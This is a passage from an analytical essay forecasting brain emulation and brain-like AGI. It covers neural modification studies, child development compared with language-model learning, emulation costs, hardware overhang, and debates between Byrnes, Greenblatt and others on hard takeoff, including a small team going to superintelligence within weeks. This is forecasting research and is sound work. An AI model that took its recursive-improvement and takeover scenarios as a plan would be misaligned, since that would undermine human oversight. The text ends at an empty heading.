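$$r = I + wNr, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{I}{1 - wN}.$$

If $wN$ is 0.8, the network amplifies its input 5 times. With 10% more neurons, each connected as strongly as the old ones, it amplifies the input 8.3 times, and with 20% more, 25 times. With 25% more, activity never settles and climbs until the neurons are firing as fast as they can, somewhat as in a seizure. Real brains limit this activity with inhibitory neurons and by adjusting their connections. A developer could also reduce $w$ to compensate, but that would alter the connections that store what the person knows.

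In the nearest real experiment, Lei Xing and colleagues (2021) gave mice *ARHGAP11B*, a gene found only in humans that makes the developing cortex produce more neurons. The adult mice had a larger cortex, with more neurons in its upper layers. They were better at adapting their memory when a task changed, which fits the idea that more cortex helps. They were also less anxious, so a developer who wanted only better memory would have changed their temperament too.

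### What small changes do to a mind

Bostrom notes that developers could easily try adding neurons to one part of an emulation's cortex, or making its neurons more or less excitable. But they wouldn't necessarily know beforehand what these changes would do. Drugs and genes offer the closest guide, because they make small changes to brains already well adapted to their surroundings.

In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues bred mice with extra NR2B, part of a receptor that helps synapses strengthen. The mice learned faster and remembered longer. Two years later Feng Wei and colleagues found that mice with the same kind of change also reacted more strongly to lasting pain from inflammation. This makes sense because the brain uses similar machinery to store a memory and to become sensitised to pain. But someone who knew only how clever mice usually behave would have had no reason to expect the stronger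 reaction to pain.

The same change can help one person and harm another. Venkata Mattay and colleagues (2003) gave amphetamine to volunteers with different versions of *COMT*, a gene that affects how quickly the front of the brain clears dopamine. In people with the fast version, the drug made this area work more efficiently. In people with the slow version, who probably had enough dopamine already, the drug worsened performance on the hardest memory task. An upgrade that worked on one person's emulation might therefore fail on another's.

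Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) tested three "smart drugs", including modafinil, on a puzzle that requires packing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Forty volunteers worked longer and tried more moves on the drugs than on a placebo, but packed slightly less value. Those who were above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. The researchers attribute this to a more random search for solutions.

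Some changes to the brain alter what a person wants. Dopamine agonists treat the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) surveyed 3,090 patients and found problems such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating in 17.1% of those who took these drugs and 6.9% of those who didn't. The drugs may not have caused the whole difference, but the survey gives a developer good reason to check an emulation's motives after a change meant only to improve its performance.

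Drugs reach many parts of the brain at once, whereas an emulation's developer could alter a single group of cells. That should reduce side effects but would not eliminate them, because the same cells and chemicals in a brain often serve several purposes.

### Whether children develop smoothly

A brain-like AGI that learned from its own experience would resemble a child more than an adult. If children gained their abilities at a steady pace and in a fixed order, a forecaster might use childhood as a timetable for the AGI's progress. The vocabulary spurt is a good test of whether the pace is steady, because many psychologists believed that toddlers learn words slowly until they know about 50 and then suddenly speed up.

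*Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt* (Ganger and Brent, 2004) argues that earlier researchers found spurts because of how they looked for them. A common method was to check whether a child had learned, say, ten new words in two and a half weeks. By that test, 13 of 18 children in one study had a spurt. But any child who reaches a vocabulary of 60,000 words by age 18 must pass such a threshold at some point, whether the pace rises suddenly or gradually. As with some emergent abilities in language models, the apparent jump could come from the measure.

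Ganger and Brent instead used journals in which parents wrote down their children's words each day. For each child they plotted new words per day against the number of words already known, and fitted two curves. One was an S-shaped logistic curve, with a slow stage, a transition and a faster stage:

$$y = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-b(x-c)}}.$$

Here $x$ is the number of words known, $a$ is the later learning rate, $b$ is the sharpness of the transition and $c$ is its midpoint. The other was a quadratic curve, which also has three adjustable constants but no such transition. A child had a spurt if $c$ lay in the expected range and the data were at least 100 times as probable under the logistic curve:

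| Words counted | Children | Clear spurts |
|---|---|---|
| First 90 words | 20 | 4 |
| First 90 nouns | 11 | 1 |
| Up to 150 words | 18 | 3 |

The three groups overlap, so the rows are not independent tests. When the researchers added 18 children from earlier studies to the original 20, they counted 5 spurts among the 38 children.

With 80 observations, odds of 100 to 1 require the quadratic curve's typical error to be only about 6% larger than the logistic curve's. The researchers had also smoothed each child's record over nine words at a time, so neighbouring points share data and the odds are overstated. This makes the few positive results less secure, which supports the conclusion that spurts are uncommon. However, the 20 children were all twins, and their parents may have missed words.

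Moore and ten Bosch (2009) reached a similar conclusion in *Modelling vocabulary growth from birth to young adulthood*, where a single growth curve described data from almost 1,800 children quite well. Group data can't settle the question alone, because sudden spurts at different ages would average out to a smooth curve. In animal experiments described by Randy Gallistel and colleagues (2004), average learning curves rose gradually, but most individual animals went abruptly from hardly responding to responding steadily. Ganger and Brent avoided this problem by fitting a curve to each child's data separately.

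Psychologists have had a broader version of the same argument about reasoning. In Jean Piaget's theory, children develop in stages, and each new stage changes how they think about many problems at once. A child who understands that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change the amount should soon understand that reshaping a ball of clay doesn't change its weight. But children often grasp the second a year or more later.

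Robert Siegler proposed instead that children use several strategies at any one time and gradually change how often they use each. To add 3 and 5, a child might count from one, count on from five, or remember the answer. Earlier researchers had concluded from average solution times that young schoolchildren always counted on from the larger number. In a 1987 study, Siegler asked children after each problem how they had solved it, and they reported counting on from the larger number only just over a third of the time.

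If Siegler is right, a child's test scores can rise smoothly even though each strategy first appears suddenly. This resembles the theory that a language model's smooth loss curve is the sum of many abrupt gains. Human development is therefore not a clear example of a learning system in which every ability grows gradually, and a brain-like AGI could surprise its developers in the same way a transformer does.

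### Whether language models learn in the same order

Children might still be a guide to the order in which abilities appear. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen tested this for words in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2022) by comparing when in training several models learned each word with the age at which children usually say it. Both the models and the children were slower to learn words that tend to occur in long sentences. But the models' order depended mostly on how common a word was, while children learned words for concrete things early even when they were less common.

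The evidence from grammar is more mixed. Linnea Evanson, Yair Lakretz and Jean-Rémi King (2023) trained 48 GPT-2 models from scratch and tracked them on 96 tests of grammar and other language skills. The models learned the skills in a consistent order, which for some skills matched the order in 54 children. But the models learned all the skills in parallel, so performance on even the hardest ones began to improve early in training. A forecaster might have learned the order by studying children, but training one small GPT-2 would have been easier.

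AI models seem to develop a basic understanding of the physical world in nearly the reverse of the human order. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2025), Yijiang Li and colleagues tested 230 models that accept images on twelve abilities from developmental psychology, such as knowing that a hidden object still exists. The models did worse on abilities that people acquire in infancy than on those that come later. Larger models were better at the later abilities but little or no better at some of the early ones.

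Similar problems arise with adult work. In some fields, such as programming, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI. But 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold on the Remote Labor Index in 2026, so the hours a professional needs are a poor guide to which projects a model will complete next.

These comparisons can't show whether a brain-inspired design would do better, because the models differ from children in training as well as architecture. A child sees and handles a cup long before reading about one. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) reduced the difference in training by giving an ordinary neural network 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by one child between 6 and 25 months old. The network learned to match many everyday words to pictures. Giving a de novo design a child's experience may therefore do as much to make its development childlike as giving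 it a brain-like learning rule.

Constantinescu and colleagues (2025) found a rare case in which a brain-like feature did matter. People usually find it harder to master a second language if they start late. Language models trained on one language and then another did not show this effect, but the researchers produced something similar by adding a penalty that made the weights harder to change after a certain point, imitating the brain's declining plasticity. So copying a feature of the brain can reproduce part of human development, but only an experiment could establish which brain feature was responsible.

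### From a faithful copy to a few borrowed principles

The person's record is a starting point for predicting what a modified emulation will do, but it becomes less useful as the changes get larger. An emulation of the accountant with 1% more neurons in one area would probably still know the tax code. If it had twice as many neurons, the accountant's old exam results might be little help in predicting what it could learn, or whether it would still care about accounts.

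Developers could run experiments on an emulation instead of relying on the record of human minds. They could save its exact state, change some copies and not others, and give all of them the same tests. Because the copies would start out identical, developers would need far fewer subjects than a drug trial does to detect an effect. They could also make the change slightly larger each time, fit a curve to the results, and record a forecast for the next step, much as transformer developers do with model size. The effects of modifying emulations might then become quite predictable, but that predictability would come from the experiments, and developers would have no results when the first emulation started running.

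Predictions about brain-like AGI have a weaker starting point, because no particular person's record applies to it. Human adults show that a learning algorithm of roughly this kind can reach human ability given a human body, a human upbringing and about two decades. That suggests what such a system might eventually learn, but gives little idea of how soon, since the developer could change its senses, training and network size.

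Human psychology is least useful for predicting what a system will do when the system borrows only a few principles from the brain, such as spikes or a Hebbian memory. Transformers trained on the same data would be a better guide.

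## Whether the first human brain emulation would arrive suddenly

A faithful emulation could surprise people even if its mind were familiar, because few of them might know how close anyone was to building one. Bostrom expected some warning, but one argument for a sudden arrival is that an emulation copies a finished design.

In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, Katja Grace writes that technology nearly always improves fairly smoothly, but that emulation could be an exception because its makers would in effect be "stealing" the technology. Grace imagines an advanced civilisation that keeps its nanotechnology locked up nearby. People outside could get steadily better at picking locks for years without having any nanotechnology, and then suddenly have all of it.

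An engineer who designs a machine from scratch usually builds worse versions first, each of which does part of the job, but someone copying a brain may get nothing useful until the end. A nearly complete emulation might be unable to hold a conversation and so be of little use as a worker, while a complete one could do whatever the original person did. Modellers could therefore get steadily more of the brain right while the value of the result stays near zero and then jumps, much as an exact-match score does.

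The argument depends on how much small errors impair a brain, and the evidence is mixed. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, so an emulation with gaps in its wiring might work poorly instead of being useless. But a drug can impair memory while leaving every connection in place. An error in the model of one cell type would affect all the cells of that type, and correcting it might make a useless emulation work.

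In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the economist Robin Hanson told Horgan that an emulation requires understanding how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the brain works at higher levels. If so, researchers could build one without any theory of intelligence. They would also have few useful products before it was finished, which makes a sudden arrival more likely.

### How often technologies jump

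Past technologies give a rough idea of how unusual such a jump would be. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers expanded until 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it came:

$$\text{discontinuity} = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{old}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}}),$$

where $y$ is the record, $t$ is the date and $r$ is the earlier rate of progress per year. If a record of 600 had been rising by 2 a year and reached 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in 5 years, or a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

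AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found that 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. That share is more of an upper limit than an average, because AI Impacts picked trends it suspected of jumping. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately estimates that about 4 in 50 technologies jump, and says even this may be too high. Trends in the AI Impacts study averaged about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which gives a 2% chance of one over 20 years. A forecaster who expects emulation to jump therefore needs a specific reason to think it is unusual.

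Some historical jumps in technology happened because gradual improvement crossed a threshold. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but could not hold the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they reached that range in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. An emulation could cross a similar threshold, going from too inaccurate to do any work to able to do a whole job.

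Forecasters can sometimes predict when a technology will cross a threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start very fast to reach another continent. Grace points out that anyone tracking rocket speeds in the 1950s could have forecast that weapons would cross the Atlantic far faster as soon as rockets had the range. Forecasters could calculate the speed needed from physics. Nobody knows how accurate a brain model has to be, so a forecaster could track every measure of progress in emulation and still not know where the threshold was.

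Whether a jump appears also depends on what people measure. The first nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Similarly, the first emulation might show that software can do everything a person can, yet cost so much that it changes hardly anything for years.

### Which technology arrives last

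Emulation depends on scanning, neuroscience and computing, and Bostrom noted that the order in which they become good enough affects how much warning people get. The reasoning comes from an argument about AI in general in Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010).

In a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg argues that how suddenly human-level AI arrives depends on how hard its software is to write. If the software is easy, someone will write it as soon as the most powerful computers can barely run it. With little computing power to spare, AI can then grow only about as fast as computers improve. If the software is hard, computers will keep getting cheaper while researchers struggle with it, so the finished program can run in many copies, or very fast, from the start. Sandberg calls this spare capacity a hardware overhang. He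 concludes that it is hard to argue for an arrival that is both late and smooth.

Most of the post is about AI that people write themselves, but Sandberg adds that an overhang is possible with emulations too. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers will have run good emulations of small animals for years, and the first human ones will be slow and expensive. If neuroscience is last, the missing discovery could come when computers are already cheap. Computers could also become cheap before scanning is ready, though people would probably notice the scanners being built.

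Sandberg tried to estimate how likely each order is with the 2014 Monte Carlo model, which draws thousands of random futures from assumed ranges. In each future, emulation arrives when the slowest technology does:

$$T_{\text{emulation}} = \max\left(T_{\text{computing}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}}\right).$$

In Sandberg's model, the date when enough computing power is available depends on how much detail the emulation needs, how much a project can spend (between $1 million and $1 billion), and how long computers keep getting cheaper. Serious work on scanning starts within 30 years and takes about 10 more, with a standard deviation of 10. Work on the neuroscience starts at the same time, but its duration has a standard deviation of 30 years because Sandberg had no good way to estimate it. The model also assumes that the problem has a solution.

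Sandberg ran the model with two sets of historical data on computing power:

| | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of arrival dates | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Computing arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Computing never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |

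Switching data moves the median date by only five years, but it changes which technology is most likely to arrive last. The most likely result is a gradual arrival with plenty of warning if the model uses Koh and Magee's data, and a neuroscience breakthrough that could follow years of little apparent progress if it uses Nordhaus's. So the model's answer to whether emulation would be sudden depends on the choice of data, even if all its other assumptions are right. Sandberg says that in many ways the model only combines the author's own guesses. Hanson objected to an early version because it assumed that the cost of computing would level off permanently by about 2040.

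The model also estimates how many emulations $1 million could run on the day the first becomes possible. If sufficient computing power is the last requirement to be met, the number is between 0.001 and 1. If scanning or neuroscience is last, the number is often up to about a thousand, but in a quarter of cases it is several billion or more. Sandberg questions how seriously to take these extremes, which require the brain to be much simpler than expected and computing to keep improving for decades.

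### What an hour of emulated work would cost

A rough estimate from 2026 can be used to price the gradual case. It assumes that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mostly to hold the strengths and recent activity of its synapses in memory. At $2 an hour per chip, the emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

Suppose an emulation becomes competitive with many office workers at $50 an hour. If the cost starts at $c$ and halves every $k$ years, the wait is

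$$k \log_2 \frac{c}{50}.$$

If the cost halves every two years, the 8.6 halvings needed from \$20,000 would take about 17 years, and the 10.6 needed from \$80,000 would take about 21. The first emulations would be scientific curiosities, and people would have about two decades to prepare for cheap ones.

This comforting result assumes that somebody could build the emulation today. Computers will keep getting cheaper while scanning and neuroscience catch up, and any years that pass before the first emulation come off the wait after it. Other assumptions give very different results:

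| When the first emulation runs | Cost halves every | First price per hour | Years until $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 years | $20,000 to $80,000 | 17 to 21 |
| Today | 1 year | $20,000 to $80,000 | 9 to 11 |
| In 10 years | 2 years | $625 to $2,500 | 7 to 11 |
| In 20 years | 2 years | $20 to $78 | 0 to 1 |
| In 20 years | 4 years | $625 to $2,500 | 15 to 23 |

If the first emulation takes 20 years and computing costs keep halving every two years, it could compete with office workers almost immediately. Its entry into the labor market would be gradual only if computing improved more slowly or the first emulation came sooner. Because most of the chips are memory, the price of memory may matter more than the price of arithmetic.

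Software could raise or lower these prices. The estimate already includes savings from some clever programming, such as updating a synapse only when a pulse reaches it. A straightforward simulation would need 400,000 to a million chips, which would cost $800,000 to $2 million an hour at today's prices. Even if that price halved every two years for 20 years, it would still be about $800 to $2,000 an hour and would take another 8 to 11 years to fall to $50. A team that got its first emulation working before making it efficient would therefore give the world more notice.

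On the other hand, the savings might come quickly. In a 2008 exchange with Shulman, Hanson expected developers to find several tenfold savings fairly easily by cutting corners and checking that the emulation stayed sane. A thousandfold saving would cut today's price to between $20 and $80 an hour without better computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, doubted that anyone could save that much without understanding the brain well enough to write an AI from scratch. If Yudkowsky is right, either the savings will come slowly or a different kind of AI may arrive at the same time.

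### Growth by speed and by number of copies

After the first emulation, developers could get more work from it without changing its mind. Salamon (2011) lists two ways to do this with any software mind, which are to run it faster and to make copies. With $N$ copies running at $v$ times human speed, the total amount of work is roughly

$$W = N \times v \times w,$$

where $w$ is what the original person can do in the same time. This is easier to forecast than the effect of adding neurons, because $w$ comes from the person's record, and $N$ and $v$ depend on computers that people can count.

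For example, one forecast is that the world's stock of AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If each emulation needed 20,000 H100s, the whole stock could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of it could run 20. Doubling the number of chips would double the number of emulations, but there would be no new abilities to discover.

Engineers can also estimate the maximum speed of an emulation. A detailed brain model updates its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one update before starting the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 millionths of a second for each update. The calculations take about 11 millionths, which leaves some time for the chips to communicate. At ten times human speed, each update has to finish in 10 millionths, which is too short for the calculations alone. On these figures, early emulations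 might run a few times faster than people, but not thousands of times faster.

The formula for $W$ is too optimistic for work that people can't divide up. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must follow one another, a thousand copies finish it at most

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/1000} \approx 9.9$$

times as fast as one. Running the copies faster also speeds up the steps that consist of thinking, but it doesn't make a cell culture grow faster. Project managers know a lot about these limits from human teams, so they might forecast what a thousand emulated accountants could do fairly well.

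The calculation becomes harder when the copies work on emulation itself, which was the main subject of Hanson and Shulman's exchange. Hanson thought dozens of groups would try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He expected most to fail within a decade and outsiders to learn from their failures. He thought the first success would draw in so much money that the leader would probably be no more than about a year ahead. Growth would then speed up across the economy, as it did after farming and industry began.

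Shulman replied in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that the pace could change sharply once an emulated researcher cost less than a human one. A project that had employed thousands of people could then run millions of copies of its best engineers, and every improvement they made would let the same computers run more of them. Shulman writes $s$ for the researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, $h$ for the amount of hardware, and $e$ for the number of researchers each unit of hardware can run:

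$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h\,e(s).$$

The result depends on how fast $e$ rises with $s$. Suppose it rises as $s^p$, and a project with 10,000 researcher-years behind it can run 10,000 emulated researchers. With fixed hardware, its total would grow as follows:

| Value of $p$ | After 6 months | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 4.3 | 18 |
| 1 | 1.6 times | 2.3 | 4.6 |
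| 1.5 | 1.8 times | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Only $p = 1$ gives a steady doubling. At $p = 1.5$, the formula goes to infinity after two years, so some physical limit would have to stop the growth before then. Ten times the hardware would make everything in the table happen ten times as fast. After six months the three cases look almost the same, so early results would be a poor guide to what came next. Nobody has data for estimating $p$ in emulation research.

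Hanson answered that a firm with cheap emulations could rent them to others, so using them for its own research would mean giving up that income. The firm would therefore have no special advantage in making emulations cheaper. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that one project would leave all the others behind. But the feedback would remain, because rivals could also use rented emulations for research, and total progress would still speed up.

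The feedback also can't start while an emulated researcher costs more than a human one, as it would at $20,000 an hour. The order in which the technologies arrive therefore affects both how much warning there is before the first emulation and how fast progress is afterwards. If computing comes last, the price has to fall for years before the copies can take over much of the research, whereas they could start almost at once if neuroscience comes last.

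### What might come before an emulation

Current estimates put human emulation later than AGI. Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about a billion dollars. A human emulation would follow in the late 2040s, for tens of billions, if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. Schons thinks the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years. These emulations might also lack the update rules that a brain needs to learn. By contrast, the 2026 cost estimate's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10.

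AGI could greatly shorten the path to emulation by tracing neurons in the images and designing experiments, but it would still have to wait for chemical reactions and biological processes to finish. The same author allows 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons behave and change, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain, for a total of 7 to 20 months if everything goes well. Even a scan that took a year would need about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, which would be hard to hide. With AGI, outsiders might get a year's notice of the first emulation instead of decades.

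If AGI comes first, emulation may matter less to the economy. An emulation that cost $50 an hour would be much cheaper than a human professional, but not cheaper than an AI that did the same work for a few cents. Emulation could then arrive suddenly without causing a jump in the amount of work machines do.

Unfinished emulations might also be more useful than Grace's argument suggests. Some critics of emulation research argue that nobody will go from no working model to a complete one in a single step. Parts of the brain differ in how hard they are to reach, record and understand, so researchers will be able to model some long before others. The critics say it would be strange for a project to get all its data about the brain from the last 5% of the work.

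This objection is compatible with Grace's argument about finished workers, because knowledge of the brain could build up gradually even if the ability to copy a person arrived all at once. The objection is stronger if partial knowledge is valuable in itself, as the critics think it would be. For example, an AI developer might be able to use an accurate model of how one kind of neuron learns, even though that model would not be a person.

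Bostrom also warned in *Superintelligence* that a push for emulation might produce neuromorphic AI first. A developer who could not reproduce some part of the brain might instead fill the gap with an ordinary trained network. The critics imagine a system that behaves like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually stops doing so, because it doesn't learn the way humans do. It might be very capable, but the original person's record would be little help in predicting what it did next.

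One participant in the reading group replied to Grace that copying a brain in detail and borrowing its principles are the ends of a continuum. As researchers understand more, they can leave out more detail, and the model needs less computing power. That would make the arrival of a full emulation less sudden, since cruder systems that need less computing power would come first. It would also make the warning harder to interpret, because someone who had learned enough along the way to write a brain-like learning algorithm would not need to scan a human brain.

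## Whether a brain-like learning algorithm would give warning

A brain-like learning algorithm might arrive with less warning than an emulation. An emulation needs microscopes and laboratory workers that outsiders could notice, whereas a small team with a few computers might be able to find an algorithm. In 2025 Byrnes argued that brain-like AGI would go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years, and possibly in a single training run. (Superintelligent here means much better and faster than people at working things out in nearly every field.) If Byrnes is right, brain-inspired AI would be harder to prepare for than transformers, even if its loss curves were smooth.

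### Why Byrnes expects a sudden arrival

The argument has four premises:

1. Large language models will not become AGI, so a different kind of algorithm will have to.
2. That algorithm is fairly simple.
3. It needs very little computing power.
4. Once it does anything impressive, little work remains before it is superintelligent.

Byrnes presents the limits of language models mostly as a belief, but gives some reasons for it. These models get most of their ability by imitating human text, while people invented language and science with nobody to imitate. For example, deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language without a full language to learn from, but a language model trained without any grammatical text would not start producing grammar.

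The evidence for simplicity comes from the cortex, which Byrnes regards as one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The cortex starts out more or less random and learns what it needs. Its design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also specify the rest of the body. That design has barely changed since people lived on the African savannah, yet it was enough for people to invent farming and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so Byrnes can't say how simple the algorithm is, only that its complexity has a limit.

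Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. The AI 2027 scenario puts a similar step at millions of person-years. Byrnes's estimate is low because of how the system would learn. A language model writes fluently early on because it copies fluent writers, but a brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from nothing, so most of the work would come before it could do anything that language models can't. After that, developers could run it faster, enlarge it and copy it. They could also look up missing details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers that nobody had known how to use.

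If so, better language models would mean less warning. A new kind of AI attracts attention and money when it does something existing AI can't, and as language models improve, it has to be more capable to do that.

### How much computing power a brain-like algorithm needs

The case for cheap hardware comes from an earlier essay, in which Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, treats the brain's own activity as an upper limit. A brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses, each of which receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second. If each spike is worth one arithmetic operation, then

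$$10^{14} \times (0.1 \text{ to } 1) \times 1 = 10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{14} \text{ operations per second.}$$

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, can perform about $8 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second. Byrnes suspects that the real requirement is perhaps 100 times lower, because a program that used the brain's algorithm would not have to imitate its cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly or simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which takes far longer. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC of 2023 could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed.

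Training would also take little compute, if a human upbringing is a guide. Twenty years at $10^{14}$ operations a second comes to about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly 1/300 of the $2 \times 10^{25}$ used to train GPT-4. Byrnes guesses 1/1,000, which ten data-centre chips, each running at $10^{15}$ operations a second, could complete in about 23 days.

A reader of the same essay objected to these figures because a graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers, whereas few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell thought that training would take about 1,000 graphics cards instead of one because of the memory required.

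Byrnes has also revised the upper limit on the information stored in an adult brain, from 10 gigabytes to 100, after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all of that information 10 times a second instead of 100. The 100 gigabytes also would not fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory that Byrnes had assumed. Byrnes kept the 75%, and had already argued that a brain uses only a small part of its knowledge at any moment.

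The 75% also describes hardware needs three years after the method becomes widely known, when many people have had time to make it efficient. The amount of warning depends on how much hardware the first working version would need, and the 75% gives little idea of that. Researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, which Byrnes gives as a separate reason to expect a small first version. A university group or start-up that found a much better algorithm might take it to human level with the computers it already had.

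### Whether a weak version would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply. Greenblatt doesn't assume that language models will become AGI, and accepts that AI could go far beyond human ability, but argues that developers usually build a poor version of a technology before a good one. An early brain-like system might need 1,000 times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, while already beating people at some tasks. Greenblatt expects someone with a far larger cluster to have automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

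Byrnes replied that some specific obstacle would have to let the system do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and Byrnes couldn't think of one. Greenblatt suggested efficiency, since closing a thousandfold gap with the brain takes time. Another commenter suggested that the brain might combine something like 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. Because evolution works by small steps, each innovation must have been useful when it appeared, so a copy of the brain with only some of them should be useful too.

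Engineers may not find the parts in the order that evolution did, which weakens the evolutionary argument. A third commenter said that a modern steam engine copied piece by piece might not run until the last piece is in, and Grace argued something similar about emulation. Byrnes also pointed out that a partial copy of the brain's learning algorithm could be useful to an animal but do nothing that language models can't, in which case few people would notice it.

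Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about whether human text could give an early version a head start. Greenblatt expects developers to combine the new algorithm with imitation, or with an existing language model, because that would bring results sooner. Progress would then follow more smoothly from the existing trend. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, because people who hear a puzzling remark try to understand it, and a reflex to repeat it in similar situations wouldn't help. But developers could avoid such a reflex by using a language model for the tasks it does well and the new algorithm for the rest.

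### Crossing the human range

How long the world would spend with AI of roughly human ability depends partly on how much each increase in compute adds. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt (2025) measures ability in standard deviations among the people in a profession. The estimates use "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware. Suppose a skilled person is 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman system is 7.5 above it. If tenfold more effective compute adds $s$ standard deviations, crossing that gap takes an increase of

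$$10^{\,5.5/s}.$$

| Basis of the estimate | Standard deviations gained per tenfold increase | Increase needed to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's expectation for AI near the level of top experts | 1.2 | About 38,000 times |
| AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing itself | 2 to 4 | 24 to 560 times |
| Brain size and IQ in people | 2 to 6 | 8 to 560 times |

A brain-like system that learned from its own experience might be closer to AlphaGo Zero than to a language model. If the first working system used ten chips, as Byrnes thinks possible, its developers could rent 5,600 chips to increase their compute 560 times, and might cross the whole range in weeks. If it already filled one of the world's largest data centres, they would have to wait for new chips or better algorithms. So the size of the first working system matters at least as much as how steeply its abilities rise.

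The estimates are rough. The Go figures come from reading a graph of one training run, and the brain-size figures extrapolate a weak correlation far beyond the people it was measured in. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* finds that the human range is wide compared with the range of intelligence below it, but cautions that this is weak evidence of how quickly AI will cross the human range. Chess and Go programs took many years to cross it.

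Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks before any larger group has powerful AI. Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance of a more modest jump, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, before AI can fully automate AI research. Part of Greenblatt's case is that investors have already put huge sums into AI, as people who expect gradual progress would predict. Greenblatt counts this as only modest evidence for gradual progress, about two to one.

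### How different a successor has to be

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander describes AI methods as a family tree, in which neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010 and the transformer from 2017. AGI might need a new branch, but that branch could split off at any of these points, and a later split would leave less to invent.

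To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted $T$ years will probably last about $T$ more. If today is a random point in the gap between two breakthroughs, the chance that the next one comes within $t$ years is

$$P = \frac{t}{T+t}.$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three. It gives a 25% chance of an idea as important as deep learning within about five years. Each estimate uses only one past gap, so the rule shows little more than that a long wait isn't certain. Byrnes's forecast of "probably 5 to 25 years" is roughly similar.

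Alexander disagrees with Byrnes about what happens next. Alexander argues that the leading developers have little reason to switch while language models keep improving. If progress stalls, they will try the available alternatives and continue with whichever works, so the new approach is likely to start where the old one stopped and improve at about the same rate. This assumes that the best alternative is only slightly better than a stalled language model when they find it. Alexander also notes that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and that they now have the hardware. That would shorten the delay for a new algorithm, but it could also make the first large run of a much better one more surprising.

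Byrnes argues that such a valuable algorithm could have remained undiscovered. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely appear long after they become possible, but notes that wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin did. In 2025 Byrnes also cited the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize, to argue that a long failed search does not show that the answer is complicated. Byrnes expected language models to be no more than a useful tool in the search for the next algorithm.

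### What coding agents changed

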